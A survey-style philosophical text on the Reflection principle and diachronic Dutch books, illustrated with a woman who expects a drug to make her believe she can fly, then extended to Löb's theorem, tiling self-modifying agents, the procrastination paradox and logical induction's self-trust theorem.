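Today's two bets therefore cost her nothing on average. They work like insurance, turning a 90% chance of a slightly larger loss into a certain loss of 0.882. She loses money on average because the drug will make her overpay tomorrow. Foreseeing the scheme and refusing the first two bets would save her nothing on average if she will still accept the third. She would do better to leave her money with a friend who hasn't taken the drug.

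She could also escape the Dutch book by obeying Reflection and raising her credence that she can fly, given E, to 0.99 today. The bookmaker would then have no certain profit. But this evening she would be willing to pay him 0.99 for a ticket on her ability to fly, refundable only if the drink was harmless. If it wasn't, he would almost certainly keep the money. She would have avoided a guaranteed loss by making tomorrow's mistake today, and she would also be less careful at heights.

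Ines is right to distrust her later belief because of what will cause it. LSQ would make her confident whether or not she could fly, so her confidence tomorrow is no evidence that she can. Default self-trust may give a later judgment some initial weight, but her knowledge of the drug defeats that weight.

### Ulysses and a forgotten dinner

Ulysses seems to be in the same position as Ines. Before he reaches the Sirens, he believes that steering towards the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, while he listens, that it would bring peace and happiness. He would be foolish to think better of steering towards the rocks in advance because of this expectation.

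But a person can have reason to discount a later opinion even if she will be thinking well when she holds it. Talbott (1991), in *Two principles of Bayesian epistemology*, made this point with cases of forgetting. You are eating spaghetti for dinner. Much later you will have forgotten the meal, but you will remember that you had spaghetti on about one evening in ten. Your credence that you ate it tonight will then reasonably be 0.1. But now, with the plate in front of you, you should be nearly certain that you are eating it.

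Frank Arntzenius gives an example in which a traveller loses certainty without forgetting anything. Monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the voyage with memories of mountains. Suppose the coin sends you through the mountains. When you arrive, your memories are genuine, but you know you would have the same ones after a sea voyage, so your credence that you came through the mountains drops to one half. On the mountain path, you can foresee this doubt and see that it will be reasonable, but you should still be certain that you are in the mountains.

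We rely on a weather forecaster because she has data we lack and interprets them well. If we have reason to doubt either, we shouldn't simply adopt her opinion. LSQ damages Ines's judgment, while the spaghetti eater and the traveller lose information. Reflection doesn't account for either kind of loss. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, limits the original principle to learning and other favourable changes, and adds a backward-looking principle for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. The backward-looking principle suits the dinner case, where the later self would do well to consider what the earlier one thought.

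### Van Fraassen's reply

By 1995, van Fraassen no longer wanted to base his case on betting, since Dutch book arguments depend on a theory of decision that may be too simple. He turned to the example of Piero, a weather forecaster who gives a probability of rain on the evening news and updates it overnight for the morning news. Tonight his figure is 50%. Someone then works through his manual and finds that every possible set of overnight data would bring the morning figure below 20%. People deciding this evening whether to pack an umbrella treat his evening figure as the best available estimate of the morning one, but his own procedures show that it is not, so Piero can see that he has a problem without losing a bet.

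Van Fraassen concluded from this that a person's current opinion must lie within the range of opinions that, as far as she can now tell, she may later hold. He called this the General Reflection Principle. It covers exact opinions and also vague ones, such as the view that rain is two or three times as likely as not.

General Reflection also requires less than conditionalization, the standard Bayesian rule for learning. Under that rule, someone who learns a piece of evidence and nothing more adopts the credence she previously had on the supposition of that evidence. Anyone who expects to follow the rule satisfies General Reflection, because her present credence is a weighted average of the credences she may move to, so it lies within their range.

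Ines violates the general principle too, although her credences alone satisfy it. Tomorrow her credence that she can fly will be either 0.01 or 0.99, and today's 0.01 is just inside that range. But van Fraassen also applies the principle to expected values, such as that of the third bet. Ines gains nothing from this bet if E is false. If E is true, she gains 0.01 if she can fly and loses 0.99 if she can't. Tomorrow she will put the bet's expected value at zero in either case, because if the drug has worked she will think the price is fair. Today she puts it at 0.9 × (0.01 − 0.99) = −0.882, which is outside the range of tomorrow's values by exactly the amount she loses in the Dutch book. Van Fraassen uses the same kind of quantity to derive the 1984 principle from the general one for people who have exact credences and always know what they are. The general principle is therefore more permissive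 only for people who lack exact credences or don't always know what their credences are.

He deals with Talbott's cases by appealing to vague opinions. In his version of the example, he is sure that he ate a croissant for breakfast today and that he will have forgotten it in a year. He recommends that his later self have a definite opinion about how many croissants he used to eat each week, but no opinion about any particular day. An opinion that vague can't conflict with today's certainty. But the later self would then be ignoring useful information. If you know that you had spaghetti on a tenth of your evenings, you have a good basis for a credence of 0.1 that you had it on an evening you can't remember. Insurance companies have to reason in this way to stay solvent.

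Van Fraassen answers the Ulysses and LSQ cases with a dilemma. Reflection does not apply to a time when a person will be dead, because she will have no opinions then. He thinks something similar is true if she will only be repeating what a hypnotist or torturer has put into her head. Her words will not express her own opinions, so she can disregard them without violating Reflection.

If the bettor will still be in control of what she believes, van Fraassen appeals to her integrity. Suppose a scientist discovers that a dietary deficiency causes people to become materialists, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for five years. Van Fraassen thinks she should reply that, now that she has been warned, she will take care to change her mind only for good reasons, rather than simply predict her conversion. He compares her to people whose chilblains hurt before it rains, who start to require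 more pain before predicting rain if their chilblains get worse. The scientist can likewise notice a growing sympathy for materialism without counting it as her considered opinion. If the deficiency will also destroy her ability to do this, she will no longer be in control, and van Fraassen treats her as disabled.

The dilemma is harder to apply to cases in between. Patrick Maher describes someone who is sure that after ten drinks he will be overconfident about driving, and who regards this overconfidence as truly his own. Van Fraassen calls the example unrealistic, because drink sometimes makes people gloomy and ten drinks is not so different from the extreme cases. He admits that he can't exclude milder examples this way. Fatigue and infatuation distort what people believe, and few of us would say that a tired person has no opinions.

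Besides, disowning a belief doesn't stop anyone from acting on it. If van Fraassen is right, Ines will have no real opinion tomorrow about whether she can fly, but she will still pay 0.99. He defends Reflection by applying it to fewer later states, and in the states he excludes, he would give Ines the same advice as his critics. He himself suggests that the two sides may end up disagreeing only about what to call rational.

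### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs openly restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will conditionalize on true evidence. Hardly anyone is certain of that, so Briggs adds a formula for everyone else, called Distorted Reflection:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which she expects r to exceed the credence that her later evidence will support. If D is zero, she should adopt r. For Ines, D is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so her credence should be 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01.

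The formula is more useful when the later opinion is only slightly unreliable. In another of Maher's examples, your friend Persi is a magician, and you are 90% sure that he knows how a fair coin landed. He is so eloquent that if he tells you "heads", you will become certain of it. Supposing that he will convince you the coin landed heads, you should now be 95% confident that it did, because there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 5% chance that he doesn't know but guesses correctly. D is therefore 0.05, and you should accept nearly all of your later confidence.

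Even when LSQ is a possibility, how far you should defer to your future belief can be a matter of degree. In a variation by Briggs, something other than the drug could also persuade you that you can fly, such as God descending from the clouds and announcing it. Suppose you give such an announcement and a dose of LSQ a one-in-a-million chance each, and then learn that tomorrow you will be 99% confident that you can fly. With Briggs's other figures, D is about 0.49, and your credence today should rise to about one half. At a party where nine drinks in ten contain LSQ, the same news should make almost no difference to your credence.

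Briggs acknowledges that Distorted Reflection follows from the probability calculus. Like Bayes's theorem, it helps a person calculate something difficult from easier parts, but she has to supply the parts. Ines estimates D using her present view of what various pieces of evidence would support. If she is already a poor judge of evidence, she may mistake an improvement in her later opinion for a large distortion.

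D can also be zero for a bad reason. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who knows that he sometimes misjudges evidence but thinks he is as likely to overestimate its force as to underestimate it. His expected errors cancel, so he satisfies Reflection. Briggs points out that a person who expected to reason very badly, but had no idea in which direction she would err, would also satisfy something close to Reflection.

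### Does a certain loss reveal incoherence?

If Ines is right to distrust tomorrow's belief, we need to explain why her distrust exposes her to a sure loss. Many people who reject Reflection would not want to answer that diachronic Dutch books never show irrationality, because they want to keep David Lewis's diachronic Dutch book argument for conditionalization.

Briggs tries to separate the two by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Someone who believes both that it is raining and that it isn't is incoherent, because the two beliefs can't both be true. Someone who believes that she holds two such beliefs may only be wrong about herself. Her belief about herself could also be true, since people sometimes contradict themselves.

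Briggs applies this distinction to betting with a suppositional test. We take the bets that a person actually makes and work out how they would turn out in every possible world, including worlds in which she bets differently. The bets reveal incoherence only if they lose in every world.

If the drink was harmless, Ines has made only today's two bets and has lost 0.882. But those bets would win 0.01 + 0.098 = 0.108 in a world where E is true and she can't fly, so they show only that she doubts herself. If the drink contained LSQ, she makes all three bets, and together they don't come out ahead in any possible world. That seems correct, because she has now changed her credence without evidence to support the change. The change was incoherent, but she was right to expect it.

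Someone who fails to conditionalize also fails the test if we assume, as Briggs does following Lewis, that she can't be mistaken about her evidence. Once she has learned something, we then consider only worlds in which it is true, and in those worlds her bets always lose.

In *Diachronic Dutch Books*, Anna Mahtani uses this assumption to argue against the test. Suppose the drink was harmless, and that tomorrow someone offers Ines a bet on whether she can fly. She notices that she isn't tempted, and so learns that her credence is not 0.99. E is therefore false in every world we may consider, and her two bets lose in all of them, so she is incoherent by Briggs's test. Yet she has reasoned well throughout, and we have added only that she knows her own opinion.

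Briggs accepted this result in correspondence with Mahtani. On this view, a coherent person must be certain that she will conditionalize, and doing so by luck isn't enough. Mahtani replies with an example from chess. A master tells an onlooker that one of the players can force checkmate in two moves. The onlooker knows the rules, works quickly through the possible moves and correctly identifies the player. She is confident of her answer but admits that she may have made a mistake. Mahtani thinks it would be unreasonable to call her incoherent. This seems right, because otherwise nobody who took an honest view of her own reasoning could be coherent. Mahtani concludes that the test fails and that the arguments for Reflection and for conditionalization either both succeed or both fail.

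Michael Rescorla offers another way to separate them in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016). He argues that once we reject what he calls dubious assumptions of infallibility, a person who violates Reflection is not vulnerable to a sure loss if she has coherent credences and conditionalizes. A person who updates by any other rule is still vulnerable. If he is right, a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from people who change their beliefs badly, but not from people who merely suspect that they will. Lewis's argument would still hold, and Ines could keep her distrust.

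In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani later proposed a replacement for Briggs's test. Logicians call a set of sentences inconsistent if they can't all be true however we interpret the non-logical words in them. Similarly, Mahtani calls an agent incoherent if she would accept as fair a set of bets that would lose under every such interpretation of the claims involved. She argues that the Dutch books for the probability axioms pass this test and that the one for Reflection doesn't, but she leaves conditionalization undecided. One objection to her proposal is that it doesn't really block the argument for Reflection and fails to support some very plausible requirements of coherence.

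### Being unsure of one's own credences

Van Fraassen's derivation and Briggs's restricted principle assume that people know exactly how confident they are. Several philosophers have described ways of updating beliefs that would make someone without this knowledge violate Reflection, and some of them argue that she can still be rational.

For example, Ines is about to glance at an envelope that is equally likely to be from her aunt or a stranger. If it is from her aunt, she will recognise the handwriting and become certain that it is from her aunt. If it is from a stranger, her credence that it is from her aunt will stay at 0.5, but she won't be able to tell whether the slight familiarity she feels amounts to recognition. She will therefore be unsure whether her credence is 1 or 0.5. If she could tell that it was 0.5, she could infer that the letter was from a stranger.

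Her expected later credence is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, while her present credence is 0.5, which violates Reflection. A bookmaker who could read her mind and set his price according to her credence could guarantee himself a profit. But his price would then reveal her credence to her, and if she understood his method, she would change her mind before betting.

Suppose instead that he has to make the same offers whatever she thinks. If he charges 0.7 for a ticket that pays 1 if the letter is from her aunt, she will buy only when she has recognised the handwriting, and she will gain 0.3. If he charges 0.5, she may buy whether or not she has recognised it, and on average she will break even. Whatever bets he offers, the ones she accepts after looking at the envelope are on average at least fair by her present beliefs, so no combination of them with today's bets can guarantee a loss.

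With LSQ, the bookmaker doesn't need to know what anyone believes. He can offer everybody at the party a ticket on being able to fly for 0.99, and only the people who have had the drug will buy it. Ines can therefore be willing to let her later self decide about the letter but not about flying, although she violates Reflection in both cases. She cares whether her later self will choose well by the standards she has now, and a match between expected and present credence is only a rough guide to that.

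### Losses spread over two selves

These replies all treat a loss that involves both today's and tomorrow's Ines as a possible sign that something is wrong with her. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives a reason to question this. He holds that, in judging rationality, a person's relation to herself at another time is not importantly different from her relation to someone else. We should evaluate the person at a time, which he calls a time-slice. His view conflicts with both conditionalization and Reflection, since each is a rule for how a person's credences at different times should fit together.

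Imagine that Ines drank only water and that her flatmate took the LSQ. The bookmaker buys a ticket on human flight from Ines for 0.01 and sells an identical one to the flatmate for 0.99. Together they are certain to lose 0.98. Nobody would infer that Ines was irrational or should have moved her opinion closer to her flatmate's. On Hedden's view, we have no more reason to infer this if the second person is Ines herself the next day. Each accepted a price she considered fair, and the loss shows only that they disagreed.

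Christensen had already made this comparison, arguing that a person's beliefs at different times need not be consistent with each other, any more than two people's beliefs must be. Briggs replies that inference and planning require a person's earlier and later selves to fit together better than two strangers do. A thinker does depend on conclusions she reached at other times, but she can also use other people's results, as laboratory researchers do every day. Hedden could therefore agree that she needs earlier conclusions but deny that they have to be her own.

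His view is harder to accept when people lose evidence. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that a person should keep a belief that her earlier evidence supported, even if her later evidence no longer supports it. If she dropped such beliefs, she would foreseeably become less accurate and would be open to simple Dutch books. She could also manipulate her evidence to become more confident of what she would like to be true. For instance, she might throw away an unwelcome medical result, wait until she had forgotten it, and feel entitled to her old optimism. She need not be misjudging the evidence she has at either time, so it seems we can find the fault in her beliefs only by considering both times together.

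Defenders of time-slice epistemology can look for rules that refer only to the present but have the same effects over time as conditionalization. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising attempts so far have failed, but also sketches a new one.

This disagreement matters less for Ines. If Hedden is right, her self tomorrow is like another person, whom she should believe only if she has reason to think that person reliable. If Briggs is right, a person's beliefs should be coherent over time, but this gives Ines no reason to adjust today's beliefs to match a change that she expects to be a mistake.

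### A later self who has learned more

The case that most favours Reflection began as an objection to it. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who seems to have strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and she suspects that she will too. According to the objection, she should stand by her hypothesis for now, because expecting evidence against it is not the same as having that evidence.

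Briggs disagrees, provided that the scientist expects to get true evidence that isn't misleading and to respond to it rationally. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that three months of checking will lower her credence to 0.01 and a 20% chance that it will raise it to 0.99. Her credence today should then be 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.206. If she insists on 0.95 until the results arrive, then, like Piero with his evening forecast, she holds a credence that her own procedures undermine. She already has some evidence against the hypothesis in the record of other scientists who were once as excited as she is.

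She would have the same reason to lower her credence if a careful colleague were going to do the checking and she would never hear the result. If she expected her doubts to come from exhaustion, or from a drug in her coffee, she could be certain she would have them and still keep her present view. The fact that a later judgment will be her own gives her no extra reason to defer to it. She should defer to it to the extent that she believes her later self will have learned more, kept what she knew and reasoned well.

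## A reasoner that must trust conclusions it has not yet reached

Ines could discount her belief about flying because she knew what the belief would be and what would cause it. But she can't work out today what a later self who reasons better than she does now will conclude. If she could, she would already have the conclusion. So she has to decide how far to trust that self's reasoning without knowing what it will conclude.

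*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant 2019) calls this problem Vingean reflection. An agent should be able to trust its future self to apply its intelligence to the agent's goals, even though the agent can't predict exactly what that self will do. People manage this in everyday life. Someone visiting a new city plans her driving route but not her steps, and trusts her future self to work out the rest.

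The page *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that played Garry Kasparov. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make. They knew how it searched through possible games, and concluded from this that it was trying to win and was reasoning effectively to that end. Working through its computations by hand would only have amounted to running Deep Blue very slowly. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that an agent must approve a successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will observe, think or do. The argument for approval must therefore show that the successor will act well whatever it observes.

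Standard Bayesian decision theory hides this problem because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. An agent that knows its future self will act rationally can therefore work out what that self will do in each situation.

Most work on the problem concerns artificial agents that can rewrite their own programs, because the question can be stated precisely for them. Demski and Garrabrant argue that such an agent should treat its future self as another part of its environment, much as Hedden compares the person you will be tomorrow to someone else.

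### Approving a successor by proof

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent with a default action for each observation it might make. The default could be to do nothing. The agent also has a clever component that it doesn't fully trust, called the suggester. The suggester may propose a different action, but it must supply a proof, in some formal theory T, that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the proposed action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

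Anyone who believes that T proves only truths can see that this agent will do at least as well as its default, by its own measure of expected utility. Now suppose the suggester proposes rewriting the agent to have the same design, a better suggester, and a default at least as good as the old one. This change looks obviously safe, and the agent might try to justify it as follows.

1. The new version's code ensures that it will either take its default or take an action that T proves to be at least as good.
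2. If it takes its default, it does as well as its default.
3. If T proves that another action is at least as good, then that action is at least as good.
4. So the new version will always do at least as well as its default, and therefore at least as well as the old default.

Step 3 causes the trouble. The agent acts only on proofs in T, so it has to prove step 3 in T, for every possible observation and action. If it already had the successor's proof that some action was good, it could check the proof itself and wouldn't need step 3. It has to endorse the successor's proofs in general because it doesn't yet know what the successor will prove.

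### Löb's theorem

The agent wants T to prove that if T proves S, then S is true. This conditional is written □S → S, where □S means "T proves S". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that whenever T proves this conditional, T also proves S.

The proof uses three facts about any reasonably strong theory T. If T proves a sentence A, it also proves that it proves A. T can prove this general fact about itself, written □A → □□A. T can also prove that if it proves both A and A → B, then it proves B. Now suppose that T proves □S → S. By a technique of Gödel's, there is a sentence L that T proves is equivalent to □L → S. In effect, L means "if T proves this sentence, then S".

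1. Suppose □L. Then T proves "□L → S", because L is equivalent to it. T also proves □L, so T proves S. This gives □L → □S.
2. We assumed that T proves □S → S. Combining this with step 1 gives □L → S.
3. But "□L → S" is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L. Together with step 2, this means that T proves S.

If S is "0 = 1", the conditional means that T doesn't prove a contradiction. A theory that proves its own consistency therefore proves that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If T proved the conditional for every S, it would prove everything.

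In the agent's case, S is the statement that an action is at least as good as the new default. If T proved step 3 for all actions and observations, it would also prove that every action is at least as good as the new default, including actions that would wreck whatever the agent cares about. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the new default would then be the worst of all possible policies. An agent that instead uses an ordinary theory such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't prove step 3 and so can't justify the rewrite. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle, a name that comes from work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, which Yudkowsky announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. "Tiling" agents approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, which approve similar agents in turn, as in a pattern of tiles.

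The same obstacle affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. In Fallenstein and Soares's terms, the machine's default is to remain a Gödel machine, and it can't prove that the theory it would keep using is consistent. This also makes it hard to prove that any change beats the default. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a machine that used one might approve the best possible action by accident, and the Gödel machine can't rule out that this would happen if it kept its default.

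The difficulty arises in standard logics of knowledge and belief as well as in formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several of these logics become inconsistent once they can express self-referential sentences. A logic of knowledge normally includes the principle "if I know that P, then P", and counts the principle itself as something known. Löb's argument then yields P, whatever P is. In a logic of belief, the modest principle "I don't believe a contradiction" is enough to produce the same inconsistency. The paper proposes two replacement logics that avoid this problem and are meant to remain defensible models of human-like knowledge and belief.

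### Successors with weaker theories

An agent can avoid the obstacle by approving only successors that use a weaker theory. Let T₀ be ZFC. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axioms that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that whatever T₆ proves is true, so it can approve a successor that uses T₆. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

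Starting from T₁₀₀₀ would only postpone the end. A successor with a weaker theory could still be faster and have better ideas. But it is strange that an agent must give up some of its mathematical assumptions each time it improves, and Fallenstein and Soares don't consider this a satisfactory solution.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The original agent would then have to endorse only the judgment behind a particular action, not every judgment the second agent might make. For Ines, this would be like asking her older self for an opinion on the aunt's money without giving her access to the account. The paper says the problem becomes much harder if the second agent can act, and for that case it proposes another solution that uses a nonstandard notion of when a sentence is assertible.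 Ines can't use the first arrangement for long, since the older Ines will eventually control the money.

### A button that nobody presses

Since proof is so demanding, the agent might simply adopt trust in its successors as an axiom. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose only goal is that somebody presses a certain button. It doesn't care when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation a moment later. It reasons:

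1. Suppose I don't press the button now.
2. At the next moment, I will either press it or have found an argument that it will get pressed later anyway.
3. I trust my later reasoning, so in either case the button will get pressed.
4. So I don't need to press it now.

At the next moment the agent reasons in the same way, so it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Ines could similarly leave her aunt's money in the bank each January because she expects that by the next January she will either have sent it to the malaria charity or have good reason to think she will send it later. Each time, she would be relying on the judgment of a later self who can rely only on a still later one.

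The reasoning would be harmless if the sequence had a last moment. The final agent couldn't pass the task on, so it would press the button, and all its predecessors would have been right to wait. The paradox also depends on the agent's indifference to delay. If waiting made the outcome even slightly worse, pressing the button now would be better than leaving it to a later self.

The Löbian obstacle also prevents the paradox. An agent that uses ZFC can't prove that its successor's arguments are sound, so it can't justify waiting and presses the button by default. A solution that lets an agent trust its successors must therefore also keep it from putting things off forever. Paul Christiano and others tried to get around the obstacle with a system that used probabilities instead of proofs, but Fallenstein and Soares report that it had almost the same paradox.

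In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem that shows how trust without an end can go wrong. If each theory in an infinite series includes the standard axioms of arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then the theories have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which a theory's axioms are all true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Such a theory could prove that the button gets pressed at some time, but that time would have to be one of the extra numbers, later than every moment that actually arrives.

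Limited trust can avoid this. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that prove only truths, where each theory proves that the next is right about claims that every number, or every moment, has some property a computer could check. One such claim is that the agent never destroys the world. The claim that somebody eventually presses the button isn't of this kind, because it requires a press at some moment but sets no limit on how late. An agent that uses one of these theories can approve a successor that uses the next, and so on indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares extend the result to agents that add up utility over time and give later utility less weight.

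Demski and Garrabrant say that a successful theory of Vingean reflection must "walk the narrow line" between the obstacle and the paradox. In 2019, the results applied only to limited kinds of decision procedure, such as looking for an option above some threshold of acceptability rather than the best one.

### A market in mathematical claims

A person rarely has a proof that her future reasoning will be sound. She has some experience of how she reasons, and she expects to be right most of the time. To describe this kind of trust, we need credences about matters that pure thought could settle.

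Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such credences. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then this follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require a person to be at least as confident of what follows from a claim as of the claim itself, so she would have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if she had never calculated it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each sentence φ of a formal language has a share that pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in φ on day *n* is 0.5, anyone can buy or sell a φ-share that day for 0.5. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover, called the deductive process, adds the sentences it proves to a list.

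A trader is a strategy for buying and selling in response to the day's prices. It exploits the market if its possible gains, judged by what the deductive process has established so far, grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no efficiently computable trader can exploit. "Efficiently computable" means, roughly, that a program can work out the trader's strategy for day *n* in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. This condition is weaker than a ban on all Dutch books. A bookmaker who knows a theorem that the reasoner hasn't reached can still win a bet, but no efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited gains while risking only limited losses.

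Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can satisfy this condition. Their program simulates the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into one large trader. Each day it looks for prices that limit how much the combined trader can gain, however the facts turn out. The limit is 1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, so the total gain never exceeds 1.

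If a pattern in mathematics can be spotted efficiently, the prices must eventually reflect it, because otherwise a trader could profit from it forever. A logical inductor will therefore give a credence of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, assuming there is no quick way to predict such digits. It can also learn to trust a source that it can't check. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often gave results without proofs, and G. H. Hardy, who tried to prove them. After verifying enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could believe new ones that he could not yet prove.

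### Expecting future expectations

A logical inductor can apply the same methods to its own future prices, because its program is itself something the formal language can describe. Let Pₙ(φ) be its credence in φ on day *n*, and let Eₙ(X) be its expectation on day *n* of some quantity X between 0 and 1. X might be the output of a program that the inductor hasn't yet run. Let *m* be a later day, given by a rule that depends on *n*, such as *n* + 1 or 2*n*. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

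Eₙ(Xₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ)").

Xₙ is the quantity being estimated on day *n*, taken from a list that an efficient program can write out. The quotation marks enclose what the inductor is estimating on day *n*, here its own expectation on day *m*. The sign ≈ₙ means that the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as *n* grows, so the inductor's current expectation comes to match its current estimate of its later expectation. The same holds for credences. If the inductor assigns probability 0.1 to its later credence in φ being 0.96 and probability 0.9 to its being 0.02, its credence now should be about 0.1 × 0.96 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.114.

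The result resembles Reflection, and a betting argument explains it. Suppose a "forecast share" pays whatever a φ-share costs on day *m*, and that today a forecast share costs 0.6 and a φ-share costs 0.4. A trader can sell a forecast share, buy a φ-share and keep the difference of 0.2. On day *m*, she sells the φ-share and uses the money to pay what she owes on the forecast share. If gaps like this kept appearing, she could profit without limit, so in a logical inductor's market they have to close.

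The bookmaker profited from the same kind of gap in Ines's prices, but with LSQ, tomorrow's price was wrong. Traders in the logical inductor's market would exploit a later price that was repeatedly and predictably wrong, just as they would an earlier one.

Even so, a reasoner can satisfy the equation without trusting its later self. Suppose its credence in φ is 0.5, and it is certain that it will later compute whether φ is true and then become sure of the opposite. Its expected later credence is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, the same as its credence now. Like Rational Joe, it expects its errors to cancel, even though it believes its later self will be wrong in either case.

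### The self-trust theorem

The reasoner in this example needs to believe that when its later self is confident, that self is usually right. The logical version of this was □S → S, which a consistent theory can't prove for every S. Garrabrant and colleagues replace proof with high credence and ask, roughly, that if the reasoner supposed that it would later have a credence above *p* in φ, its credence in φ on that supposition would be at least *p*. Their theorem says that

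Eₙ("1(φₙ) · Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)") ≳ₙ pₙ · Eₙ("Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ)").

The symbols have the following meanings.

- φₙ is the claim under consideration on day *n*, and 1(φₙ) equals 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
- Pₘ(φₙ) is the credence that the inductor will have in that claim on the later day *m*.
- pₙ is a threshold, such as 0.95.
- Ind(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ) equals 0 if the later credence is at or below the threshold and 1 if it is clearly above it. In a narrow band just above the threshold, it rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The width of this band is a small number, δₙ.
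- ≳ₙ means that as *n* grows, any amount by which the left side falls short of the right shrinks to zero.

In the earlier example, the inductor's credence in φ was 0.114, and it gave a 0.1 chance to later having a credence of 0.96. If the threshold is 0.95 and the band is narrow enough that 0.96 lies beyond it, the right side is 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. The left side is the inductor's credence that φ is true and that it will later be confident of φ, which must be at least about 0.095. Dividing by the 0.1 chance of later confidence gives at least about 0.95. The inductor thinks φ is unlikely now, but on the supposition that it will later be more than 95% confident of φ, it is at least about 95% confident of φ.

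The reasoner that expected to react insanely fails this test. It assigns probability 0.5 to later becoming certain of φ, so the right side is 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. But it thinks φ will be false in every such case, so the left side is 0.

The band around the threshold deals with self-referential sentences. Let φ be the sentence "on day *m*, the inductor's credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later credence is 0.5 or more, φ is false. The inductor can prove this, so on the supposition that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, its credence in φ should be close to 0. It is right not to defer to its later self in this case, so always deferring would be a mistake even for a reasoner with no other reason to distrust its future judgments.

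Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend who can read your beliefs with a precise brain scanner. She asks how likely you think it is that at ten tomorrow morning you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. If you became sure that you would, you would have to give the claim a high probability, making it false, and if you became sure that you wouldn't, you would have to give it a low one, making it true. A logical inductor's credence in such claims settles so close to 80% that no efficient method can predict whether it will be above or below. Because the theorem uses a blurred threshold, the inductor can't measure its later credence precisely enough to exploit these cases.

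### How this avoids Löb's theorem

The inductor's trust in its underlying theory is also limited. Suppose it reasons from Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. For any computable function *f*, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day *n* that no proof of a contradiction from these axioms has *f*(*n*) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as *n* increases. But its credence that the axioms are consistent, meaning that no proof of any length derives a contradiction from them, does not approach 1, because the axioms don't settle the question.

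The inductor learns this trust. If an efficient program can list a series of inconsistent theories, the inductor comes to distrust them long before anyone could find their contradictions by searching for proofs. Its trust rests on observation, as Fricker demands, although it must also use its own reasoning to interpret what it observes.

The theorems do not show how an agent with these beliefs should decide what to do. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their program is not a decision-making algorithm and doesn't choose what to think about next. It could be confident that its later self will judge correctly whether the button will be pressed, but it has no way to decide whether to press it.

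### Early days, interference and values

The theorems hold only in the limit. Someone could replace a logical inductor's credences for its first million days with nonsense, and it would still count as a logical inductor, because traders can make only a finite profit in a finite time. So knowing that a reasoner is a logical inductor doesn't guarantee that its credences today deserve any trust, or that it trusts itself today. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds on how fast the prices improve are poor and that the program uses resources inefficiently. Ines has twenty-five years, and no one has shown that she reasons like a logical inductor.

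The theorems also assume that the later credence comes from the same process, working correctly. Pₘ(φₙ) is what the inductor's program computes on day *m*, even if a damaged machine would display something else. LSQ would break this connection for Ines, because something other than her reasoning would set her confidence tomorrow. Fallenstein and Soares allow for this kind of interference. Their agent assigns a probability to its procedure no longer describing its behaviour at the next step, and an expected utility to that outcome. It must take both into account before it approves a rewrite, but the model treats these figures as given. Ines has to estimate them when she wonders how likely comfort is to corrupt her.

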